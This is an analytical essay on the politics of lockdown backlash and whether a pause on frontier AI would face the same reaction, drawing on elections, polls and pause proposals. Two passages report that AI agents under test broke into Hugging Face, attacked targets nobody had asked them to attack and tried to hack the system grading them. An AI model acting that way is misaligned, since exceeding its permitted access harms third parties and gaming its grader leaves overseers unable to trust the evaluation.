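Parents also took their complaints to school boards, the elected bodies that run most American school districts. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, recorded 92 attempts in 2021 to recall a total of 237 board members, more than twice as many attempts as in any earlier year it had tracked. Few reached a vote. In San Francisco, where most pupils had learned remotely for at least a year, voters removed three board members by large majorities in February 2022. The city is overwhelmingly Democratic, so party loyalty can't explain that result. But the board had also angered voters by trying to rename 44 schools and by changing admissions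 at a selective high school.

### What happened at elections

In the first months of the pandemic, lockdowns raised support for the governments that imposed them. By the end of March 2020, 52% of Britons approved of the government and 26% disapproved, the best net rating since YouGov began asking in 2003, according to The Independent (2020). *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) compared people in western Europe who happened to answer a survey just before their country locked down with those who answered just after. The second group trusted the government more and were more likely to say they would vote for the leader's party.

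That design can't fully separate the effect of the lockdown from the effect of the frightening news that came with it. *Lockdown and voting behaviour* (Giommoni and Loumeau, 2022) comes closer to doing so, using a difference in rules within France. In May 2020 France kept stricter rules in some departments than in others, and voters chose their mayors in June. The study compared towns on either side of the boundary between stricter and looser rules, and found that incumbents won a larger share of the vote where the rules were stricter.

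New Zealand's Labour Party won half the vote in October 2020 after keeping the virus out, which gave it the first single-party majority since the country adopted proportional representation. Donald Trump lost votes where more people caught the disease. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US presidential election* (Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth, 2021) estimated that he would probably have won with about 5% fewer cases. In 2020, voters seem to have judged governments by how well they prevented harm from the virus.

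This is surprising given earlier research. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American counties over several presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 or so of later damage. Tabarrok's argument predicts this pattern.

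A lockdown prevents harm, but voters experience it more like relief because they can see the government acting during a disaster that is already on the news. In October 2020, New Zealanders could also see what was happening in Britain and the United States. Healy and Malhotra's finding fits stockpiles and flood defences better, since governments put those in place before anyone is frightened. It also suggests that voters should reward a lockdown less once they can no longer see the danger.

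The reward faded, but it's hard to find evidence that voters later punished governments specifically for lockdowns. New Zealand's Labour Party fell to 27% in 2023, when voters were also angry about prices and crime. The Labor government in the Australian state of Victoria won re-election comfortably in November 2022, despite Melbourne's long lockdowns. That same month, Florida's Ron DeSantis, who had reopened schools early, won a second term by 19 points, and Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer, who had imposed some of the strictest rules in the Midwest, won by almost 11. Steve Sisolak of Nevada, who had closed the Las Vegas casinos, was the only sitting American governor to lose that November.

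Neither these results nor Jain's poll isolates the effect of the restrictions. Voters who approve of a party's record on COVID-19 may not base their vote on it, and some who left the Democrats over school closures may now give other reasons. But if lockdowns had caused severe, lasting electoral damage, it should have appeared in Victoria and Michigan.

### Measles and bird flu

Florida's response to a measles outbreak is the clearest example of the backlash changing how officials handled a later disease. In February 2024 several pupils at an elementary school near Fort Lauderdale caught measles. Health officials normally tell unvaccinated children who may have been exposed to stay home for 21 days. Joseph Ladapo, the state's surgeon general and a prominent critic of lockdowns, left the decision to parents, and a letter to families mentioned the harm to healthy children's education from keeping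 them out of school. The outbreak ended after about ten cases. Most pupils had been vaccinated, so we can't judge from the result whether the decision was safe.

Other Republican states have kept the old practice. When measles spread in South Carolina in October 2025, officials sent more than 150 unvaccinated pupils home for 21 days. Florida's choice therefore had more to do with who held the post than with any general refusal to quarantine children.

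The backlash has had a larger effect on vaccines. In May 2025 the American health department cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 projects that used the same mRNA technology as the main COVID-19 vaccines. These decisions came from hostility to mRNA vaccines rather than from a judgement that lockdowns had lasted too long. They will probably make lockdowns harder to avoid in a future pandemic, because a country without a vaccine has fewer alternatives for slowing a disease.

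### Which explanation fits

If success hid the danger, people should be readiest to call the restrictions excessive where the fewest died. In 2021 Devlin and colleagues put one question to people in 17 places, which allows a rough test. The table shows 12 of them, with approximate death rates from official counts in mid-May 2021. (The American survey took place that February, before some of those deaths.)

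| Place | Deaths per 100,000 | Wanted fewer restrictions | About right | Wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | under 1 | 4% | 78% | 15% |
| New Zealand | under 1 | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Singapore | under 1 | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Australia | 4 | 17% | 68% | 14% |
| Japan | 9 | 8% | 25% | 62% |
| Germany | 100 | 26% | 34% | 37% |
| Greece | 110 | 43% | 29% | 25% |
| Sweden | 140 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
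| Spain | 170 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| United States | 180 | 26% | 17% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 190 | 11% | 37% | 50% |
| Italy | 210 | 21% | 46% | 32% |

Polls contradict the prediction that people who escaped the worst of the pandemic would turn against the precautions. Across the six Asia-Pacific places in the survey, all with few deaths, the median share who wanted fewer restrictions was 13%, compared with 23% in Europe and North America. In Germany, 88% thought the country had handled the virus well in summer 2020, when it had escaped the worst. By spring 2021, after a deadly winter, only 51% did.

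Polling within Europe weakly fits the predicted pattern, since more people wanted fewer restrictions in Germany and Greece than in Spain or Britain, where more had died. But Germans and Greeks were polled as they came out of a very long winter of restrictions. New Zealanders had lived almost normally for most of the previous year, so they may have been content because the precautions had barely disrupted their lives. A better test would compare places with equally strict rules and different death tolls, but nobody has found two places that clearly meet those conditions.

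The swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 is an earlier example of a perceived false alarm. During the outbreak, 55% of people in the UK thought there was "too much fuss" about the disease, according to King's College London, compared with 14% who said so about COVID-19 in April 2020. Swine flu turned out to be much milder than feared, and Britain had not locked down to stop it, so most of the 55% were being reasonable.

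The paradox may still apply to a smaller group. Verian identified 14% of New Zealanders as "Discontented Doubters". Of these, 96% said the country had overreacted, and only 25% thought the measures had kept people safe. The question listed masks, isolation and lockdowns, so they hadn't forgotten the precautions but had decided that these didn't work. That is close to the mistake the paradox describes, because strict measures had visibly kept the virus out of New Zealand for long periods. But 57% of unvaccinated New Zealanders belonged to this group, against 6% of those with three or more doses, so anger at the mandates may have shaped their view of the other measures.

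If the public had instead recognised that the precautions did more harm than good, their resentment should match their experience, and some of it does. Swedes, who had no lockdown, were among the least likely to want fewer restrictions in 2021, and American critics' most common complaint, about how long the restrictions lasted, matches the best evidence on school closures. In a Pew survey from August 2021, overwhelming majorities of Americans said the restrictions had hurt businesses and kept people from living as they wanted, while smaller majorities saw benefits for health, according to YubaNet. More people noticed the harms than the benefits, as one would expect when averted deaths are invisible. Even so, 62% in the same survey thought the benefits were worth the cost and 37% did not, KEYT reported.

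But experience of the restrictions can't explain the divide between American parties. Republican states generally lifted stay-at-home orders and reopened schools sooner, yet Republicans are four times as likely as Democrats to say that their area had too many restrictions, and three times as likely to say that local schools stayed closed too long. Some Republicans live in strict Democratic states, and some Democrats wanted stricter rules from the start, but neither fact could plausibly reverse a difference of that size. Political identity is the best explanation of who joined the backlash in the United States.

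It is less useful for explaining how many people joined. In early 2021 the same share of Germans as Americans wanted fewer restrictions, although Germany's main parties had largely agreed on the response. German critics gravitated to the far-right Alternative for Germany, and Dutch critics to the Forum for Democracy. Among the Forum's sympathisers, 42% wanted fewer restrictions, compared with 17% of people who disliked it. The right did not always lead the opposition. In Greece, which had a conservative government, 55% of people on the left wanted fewer restrictions, compared with 34% of people on the right. People seem to have turned against the measures more readily when they already disliked whoever imposed them. Where the main parties agreed, critics had to turn to smaller ones, but in the United States they could turn to one of the two governing parties.

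## The argument from COVID-19 to an AI pause

Opponents of slowing AI development often cite the pandemic as a warning. Some people who favour an eventual pause do too, because they fear pausing too early would make the public unwilling to accept a second pause. The comparison drew new attention in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Several AI chief executives then called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, and conservative commentators replied that Americans had seen this kind of panic before.

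### What people want to stop or slow

The proposals differ in who would have to comply and how much work would stop. Protesters who marched through San Francisco demanded that the head of every major AI company promise to pause work on frontier models, the most capable ones, if every other major company in the world credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined them, liked the demand because the companies could conceivably meet it.

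In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause by a single company. The company would stop training frontier models and move its researchers to products and to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume training.

American lawmakers have proposed broader measures. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another bill, which would outlaw superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause development of advanced systems. Congress has not passed either bill.

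In the mildest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but stresses that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic has committed to doing this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

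### The argument in four steps

The argument that a pause would backfire runs as follows:

1. A pause would impose costs that people notice.
2. If the pause worked, its benefit would be a catastrophe that never happened, so people would not see it.
3. People turn against precautions when they can see the costs but not the benefits.
4. A pause would therefore discredit the people who called for it and make later safety measures harder to adopt.

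The conclusion should trouble people who take the danger seriously, because someone who expects AI to become truly dangerous in five years could accept every step of the argument and decide that a pause today would use up public patience that would be needed later.

How much this matters depends on the size of the backlash. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause now would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that a stronger measure later would reduce it by another 5. If the backlash lowers the chance that governments adopt the later measure from 60% to 40%, it increases the expected risk by a fifth of those 5 points, or 1 point. The early pause would still reduce the total risk by 1 point. It would increase the total risk only if the backlash lowered the chance of the later measure by more than 40 percentage points.

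But suppose today's models are nearly harmless, so that pausing now removes only 0.1 percentage points of risk. A backlash that lowered the chance of the later measure by 2 percentage points would then cancel the gain. The argument is therefore strongest against a pause that comes well before the danger. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for the related reason that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

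### Who compares AI with the pandemic

Many writers who make the comparison are instead arguing that the danger is exaggerated or that nobody should trust the authorities to deal with it.

Gary Bauer, a conservative campaigner, suggests in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) that the alarm over AI may be "this election year's COVID". He accuses Democrats of spreading it to damage the economy before the November midterm elections, as he believes they used the virus against President Trump in 2020. He accepts that COVID-19 was a serious disease and that AI has real dangers. He says every Democratic governor used the virus as an excuse to lock down, but he leaves out the Republicans. Stay-at-home orders were issued by 43 of the 50 governors, though the Republicans' orders were much shorter. The heads of several AI companies were also calling for a slowdown by the time Bauer wrote,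 and they have little to gain from an economic crash.

The commentator David Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, goes further and suggests that someone planned the September alarm, though he admits that "there is no direct proof". He also quotes a prediction from social media that, after COVID-19, it may be hard to persuade people to let a worldwide elite control the most powerful technology. That prediction could well be right even if nobody planned the alarm.

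*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Michael Lind, 2026) has a blunter headline but makes a more modest case. Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough to deal with AI. He thinks there is no "one" AI, only tools with particular uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, so regulating the technology as a whole makes little sense. President Trump said much the same about existing laws in September 2026, and so did Lina Khan, the competition regulator under President Biden, although she also left room for new rules. Lind's argument doesn't depend on the lockdowns having been wrong.

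Lind's approach doesn't fully address the concerns of people who want to pause training, because the danger they fear can arise before anyone uses a model in a particular field. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lind could reply that breaking into computers is already illegal, but punishing a company after an irreversible catastrophe does little good.

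*How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, by Roger Bate, contains the most developed argument about trust. The Brownstone Institute, a critic of lockdowns, published it in January 2026. Bate used to expect that fears about AI would fade, as fears about railways and bicycles had. The pandemic changed his mind because he saw governments act on worst-case models, treat dissent as a moral failing and rarely admit mistakes. Only governments and international bodies could enforce a halt to AI, and he thinks they would keep any emergency powers they gained over computing and research. He argues that private companies at least have to worry about lawsuits, competitors and their reputations.

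The pandemic supports only half of this argument. Officials did neglect the harms of their policies, as Hallett found in Britain and Collins admitted in the United States. But most of the powers didn't last. American states had dropped nearly all limits on activity by June 2021, and at least 30 later restricted what health authorities could do. Bate's confidence in competition is also awkward because, as he explains, the people most worried about AI think competition will make some company cut corners.

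*AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, a Mercatus Center column first published by Bloomberg in 2023, blames the loss of trust in public health experts on botched testing, slow vaccination, long school closures and needless economic damage. Two of the four complaints are that the country did too little. The column is therefore better evidence about who should make decisions than about how cautious they should be. Public health officials learn to put safety first, so somebody else has to weigh the harm precautions do, and the column calls for social and political scientists to design the checks on AI. *No sacred cows*, a column in The Spectator Australia, is harsher on experts, citing their record on the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. But a poor record is as much a reason to doubt experts who call AI safe as those who call it dangerous.

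*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes almost exactly the mistake that the preparedness paradox describes. It dismisses fears of AI by listing earlier predictions that failed, such as worldwide famine. One, from 2019, was that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. The paper contrasts this with the 7 million people whom COVID-19 killed over three years. But that is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Those deaths occurred even though schools closed, people stayed at home and vaccination began. A toll that precautions reduced can't be used to test a forecast of what a disease would do unchecked. If an analyst can overlook the effect of precautions against a disease that killed millions, other people could easily overlook it for an AI disaster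 that never happened.

People who warn about AI also cite the pandemic, but they compare the present with early 2020, when the virus was already spreading and most governments had barely reacted. RealClearWorld (2026) objects that these warnings are too vague about how AI would do harm, beyond taking people's jobs. Amodei has since been more specific, writing that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Hallett's finding that Britain wasted February 2020, and so needed a lockdown it might have avoided, also supports their case, because it suggests that delay can lead to harsher measures later.

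### Who would notice the costs

Lockdowns closed schools, pubs and offices within days. If AI companies stopped training new models tomorrow, the existing ones would still work, and most people would notice only that AI didn't improve over the next year. Some supporters of a pause therefore expect it to remain an abstract political question for nearly everyone.

| Measure | Who would have to obey | Who would feel it first |
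|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Everyone | Nearly every household |
| Slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes | Frontier AI companies | Their researchers and investors |
| Pause by all major AI companies | Frontier AI companies worldwide | Their researchers, investors and chip suppliers |
| Halt to data-centre construction | Builders and owners of data centres | Building workers, equipment suppliers and investors |

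The table probably understates the harm of a pause, because investors include anyone with a pension. In The Patriot Post, Bauer points to record share prices, growing retirement accounts and a construction boom that needs carpenters, electricians and plumbers. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) thinks investors scare so easily that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding. If shares fell sharply, people who never think about AI would see the loss in their savings. A halt to construction would also put people out of work immediately, while a slowdown that let companies keep selling their current models might do much less damage.

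The greatest harms of a pause could be as hard to see as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. If a two-year pause delayed those cures by two years, many people would die who could have lived, but nobody could identify them at the time. The argument from COVID-19 depends on the harms of a precaution being obvious and its benefits hidden. Much of the harm from an AI pause would be hidden too, which makes a backlash less likely than it was after lockdowns.

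However, hidden harms can become visible later, so an AI pause could be popular while it lasts and resented five years afterwards. Learning loss became easier to see when pupils took tests after schools had reopened. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a cure arrives after an AI pause, families will know who died shortly before it and may ask whether the pause was to blame.

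Strom groups Y2K with COVID-19, but the Y2K repairs caused little backlash because few people noticed their cost. A pause that binds a few companies is closer to Y2K in this respect. Unlike the Y2K repairs, which brought the computer industry extra work, a pause would cost AI companies sales. They could afford to keep complaining about it for years, though companies that had asked for a slowdown would find this harder.

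The burden could also spread to more people over time. Training a frontier model currently takes huge data centres, which governments can find. The policy analyst Anton Leicht writes in *Press Play To Continue* that "you cannot build AGI in a cave with a box of scraps". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) If researchers learned to train dangerous models on much smaller computers, governments would have to watch far more people to enforce a pause. Bate's fear of permanent control over computing would then be much more reasonable. This is a bigger problem for a pause of several decades than for one of a year or two.

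### What people would see if the pause worked

COVID-19 was killing people before the lockdowns began, but AI has caused no comparable disaster. If a pause succeeded, its supporters would have to persuade people that it had prevented a kind of disaster nobody had experienced. In this respect, an AI pause is more vulnerable to the paradox than lockdowns were.

Smaller incidents may help people imagine the danger. Amodei says that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have been catastrophic. Strom replies that the agents were only doing what they were told, in a defective test environment.

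Dillon and her colleagues found that how careful people become after a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Amodei's account of Hugging Face encourages caution, while Strom's encourages people to dismiss the incident. Amodei's outside evaluators could help by recording such incidents as they happen, since a record made at the time is harder to dismiss than an account a company gives afterwards to justify the pause.

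A pause could also produce benefits that people can see. Amodei says the question for any pause is what companies would do with the extra time, and he now has an answer, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong. If companies announced at the start that they would use an 18-month pause to build a reliable test for deception, and then published the test, people could see what the pause had achieved even if no disaster had ever been likely. Officials could rarely offer anything like this during a lockdown, although hospitals did use the time to learn how to treat patients.

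Even so, people may never agree on whether an AI pause was necessary. Researchers studying the pandemic had death records and could compare Sweden with Norway, but a worldwide pause would leave no unpaused country to compare. If companies later built the delayed models and nothing went wrong, critics would say the models had always been safe, while supporters would say the extra research had made them safe. Both could be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about what the research had achieved.

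A country that refused to pause would provide a comparison, but the outcomes that others could safely learn from would tend to make the pause look foolish. If the country's new model did no harm, people elsewhere would have good reason to think their own pause unnecessary. If the model caused a catastrophe, the evidence might come too late to help anyone, because a dangerous AI system could harm people in every country at once. Sweden's excess deaths in 2020, by contrast, were in Sweden, so its neighbours could learn from them in safety.

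### Whether voters would turn against it

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people turn against precautions with visible downsides and hidden benefits. Most Britons and Americans still endorse most of the COVID-19 measures. Voters rewarded several governments that imposed lockdowns, and evidence that they later punished governments for lockdowns is hard to find. In the early 2021 polling, people in places with few deaths, such as Taiwan and New Zealand, were among the least likely to want fewer restrictions.

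That record may be too encouraging a guide to AI, because governments imposed lockdowns when people were already frightened. An AI pause would come before the disaster, like the preparations that voters gave presidents no credit for in Healy and Malhotra's study. But withholding credit is milder than punishment, so that finding suggests voters would be indifferent to a pause rather than revolt against it.

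People also valued what lockdowns took away, such as seeing friends and sending children to school. Many people already distrust AI, however, so some would welcome a pause for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as protecting their jobs. They wouldn't necessarily feel cheated if no catastrophe came.

The main danger is a backlash from an organised minority, like the one that used its strength in the Republican Party to restrict public health powers in many American states. If opposition to AI safety became part of one party's identity in the same way, a minority could block later measures without persuading most voters.

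It is too early to say whether this will happen. Bauer and Strom present the alarm over AI as a Democratic scheme, and Trump has promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. But Leicht describes the movement for drastic action as an alliance of the populist left and right, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has expressed sympathy with the concerns behind Sanders's data-centre bill. American governors split along party lines over COVID-19 within months, so this alliance could also break up quickly once a pause was in force and one party was responsible for it.

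### Whether one pause would spoil the next

Supporters of an early pause predict the opposite, that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. Many people think nobody can stop AI development, and a successful pause would prove them wrong. Governments would learn to monitor data centres and negotiate with one another, which they shouldn't be attempting for the first time in an emergency. International agreements also take a long time to reach, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious might well be too late.

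The pandemic suggests that experience with one emergency does not always leave a country better prepared for the next. Scientists learned how to develop vaccines much faster, and most people say they would comply with restrictions again. Yet many American health officials have less power than they did in 2019, and the federal government has cancelled research on the vaccines that made lockdowns unnecessary. An AI pause could likewise lead to better monitoring technology but also to laws that forbid anyone to use it.

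The researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people in AI safety worry far too much about overregulation. She thinks stopping AI too much would do only a tiny amount of harm compared with stopping it too little. She also thinks society is unlikely to leave AI switched off for an extremely long time, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. She compares the fear of never restarting to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

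Her comparison of the two harms is a good reply to the objection that a pause would do too much harm, but it doesn't answer the argument from COVID-19 that too much caution now leads to too little later. A person could agree with Grace that underregulation is far worse and oppose an early pause for that reason. Her more relevant claim is that getting the public involved is not very dangerous, although some of her colleagues expect the public to react unpredictably. The polling on COVID-19 mostly supports her, since public opinion was fairly steady and party politics did the damage.

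Opponents who fear a permanent halt often cite nuclear power, where they believe regulators had strong incentives to prevent accidents but none to allow construction. wolajacy adds that much of AI's recent progress depends on investment that would be hard to revive. COVID-19 is a poor guide here, because lockdowns became harder to bear the longer they lasted, and people pushed for them to end. A pause that hardly anyone noticed would be less likely to provoke a backlash, but with less pressure to end it, it could also last too long unless the law that created it set an end date or clear conditions for lifting it.

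What happens after a first pause also depends on how alarming AI has become by then. A second pause would probably involve more capable systems, so people might accept it even if they thought the first was unnecessary. Florida and South Carolina handled measles very differently after COVID-19, so the memory of lockdowns did not alone determine how a state responded to the next disease.

### Leicht's case, and rivals abroad

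Leicht thinks that campaigning for a pause is a mistake even for people who care only about preventing catastrophe, because a proposed pause could do harm by failing in Congress or by passing in a bad form. This argument doesn't depend on COVID-19 or on people failing to notice an averted disaster.

Leicht expects the push for a pause to fail because ideas that unite the populist left and right rarely win over the moderates needed to pass them. Moderates can show that they are sensible by condemning the pause, and two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the data-centre bill within hours of its introduction. In spring 2026 Leicht could find no moderates who wanted a milder pause, which the more radical demand might have made look reasonable.

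Leicht thinks any pause that passed would be the wrong kind. Campaigners worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies have larger constituencies than those worried about catastrophe, so they would settle the details. Politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries and would put off the hard work of negotiating a treaty. The likely result is a pause in the United States alone. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, perhaps to countries where voters have no say. Leicht would rather start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing and use the auditors' findings to design narrower laws.

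Part of this argument became weaker a few months later, when Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, published an essay proposing a gentler version of a pause. The proposal's first step, outside evaluation, is close to what Leicht wants. But a company's support doesn't secure the votes needed in Congress, and lawmakers could still pass the domestic part and neglect the rest.

Competition from abroad is also the biggest difference between AI and the pandemic. New Zealand could close its borders and keep the virus out while it spread elsewhere, but no country can be sure of protecting itself from a dangerous model trained abroad. A national pause could therefore bring all the visible drawbacks and little safety, and people who called it pointless would have a good case. Bauer puts China 6 to 9 months behind the United States, so an American pause longer than that could give away the lead.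 TechRadar reports that Chinese critics have called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties.

Many supporters of a pause reply that they have never asked one country to stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that the debate has mostly failed to get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. His complaint holds for the San Francisco marchers, whose demand applies only if every major company stops, but less well for the data-centre bill, which would stop construction in the United States and rely on export controls to keep chips from other countries.

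Irving thinks a company could usefully stop first, as long as it was willing to start again. It could decide for itself what counted as stopping, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival. Irving also disputes that a promise to stop if rivals do is always easier to obtain than an actual pause, since a company that made one would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped. If a company stopped first, its rivals kept going, and it resumed training after a few months, it would have fallen somewhat behind, but few people outside the industry would have much to resent.

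## Polls on slowing AI, and the slowdowns tried so far

Most Americans tell pollsters they would support slowing or pausing AI, but hardly any of them have had to give anything up for it. AI companies have held back a few of their own models. Those delays are the only real tests so far of how people would react to a long pause, but they are weak tests because the delays were small and the public lost little from them.

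### What Americans say they want

In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, which makes this one of the better samples. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% versus 54%). In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found a similar share, 57%, among 8,559 people on online panels.

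A few pollsters have asked directly about a pause, since someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to halt it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers 1,509 adults polled in the summer of 2025. The question began by saying that some experts had proposed a pause, but did not mention that others opposed one. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The client, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI and summarised the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). On superhuman AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people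 could control it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

These results depend heavily on which other options the pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters from online panels to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll interviewers gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

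| Pollster and date | The choice | For a pause, ban or stop | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
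| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other answers | 30% | 47% for slowing down |

Among the same voters, support for the same ban was 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure. The lower one probably understates support for a pause, since some people who preferred standards might accept both. But most people choose a middle option when one is available. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

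### When the question mentions a cost

A pollster could measure how much a drawback reduces support by asking half of a sample about a two-year pause, and asking the other half the same question after telling them the pause would delay new cancer drugs by two years. Nobody seems to have published a poll like this, so it's unknown how many points support would fall. Pollsters have instead mentioned a drawback to everyone.

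Poll questions about AI safety often mention only one drawback, slower AI development. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Neither result is much evidence of what people would sacrifice, because slower development sounds like a benefit to the 64% who think AI is moving too fast.

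Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if these meant ceding the lead in AI to China, but gives no exact figure. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, about 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

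Most Americans care about the US lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. They may be willing to risk the lead partly because many think the country has already lost it. In June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026). Both of the China questions were about rules or caution rather than a pause. A pause would give up more of the lead than rules would, so support for it might be lower.

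Delayed medicine is probably the downside of slowing AI most likely to change minds. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts, a higher share than for any other benefit. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research, the only one of seven areas where a majority did.

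Economic growth looks like a weaker argument against a pause, at least for now. In the same Bryson Gillette survey, 70% thought faster growth was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, only 19% expected AI to be good for the economy. Few people will worry about losing growth they don't expect, though that could change if a pause hurt their savings.

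About 8 in 10 adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important without having to choose between them.

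### Why approval now says little about approval later

Early approval of the COVID-19 measures predicted later opinion well in Britain but poorly in the United States, where support for more restrictions collapsed. Those early respondents were already living with the virus and the closures, whereas people polled about an AI pause are guessing how they would feel about a loss they have not had, in return for protection from a disaster they have never seen. Polls taken now also cannot measure the reluctance that Italians showed when an extension was longer than they had expected, because no pause has begun and nobody expects one to end on a particular date.

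The swing from 63% to 21% is another reason for caution. Once a pause was in force, its opponents could argue against it without defending unregulated AI, by promising mandatory safety standards instead. Voters in that poll preferred such standards to a pause by about three to one.

AI companies and their investors would also campaign much harder against a pause that was costing them money. It is unclear how well this would work, since 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Party loyalties on AI have barely formed. Labow reports that when people were asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. If one party imposed a pause, many of the other party's voters might come to believe that they had always opposed it.

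Approval could also rise, as it did in the United States for remote schooling. The polls are good evidence that a government could introduce a slowdown without going against public opinion, but they provide very little evidence about whether the public would still support it three years later.

### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

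Withholding the full model mainly affected outside researchers, who could not study or build on it, and took away nothing the public already had. Even so, many researchers reacted with scorn. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that perhaps people should stop having babies, since new humans could spread fake news too. In August, two recent computer science graduates announced that they had built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of computing.

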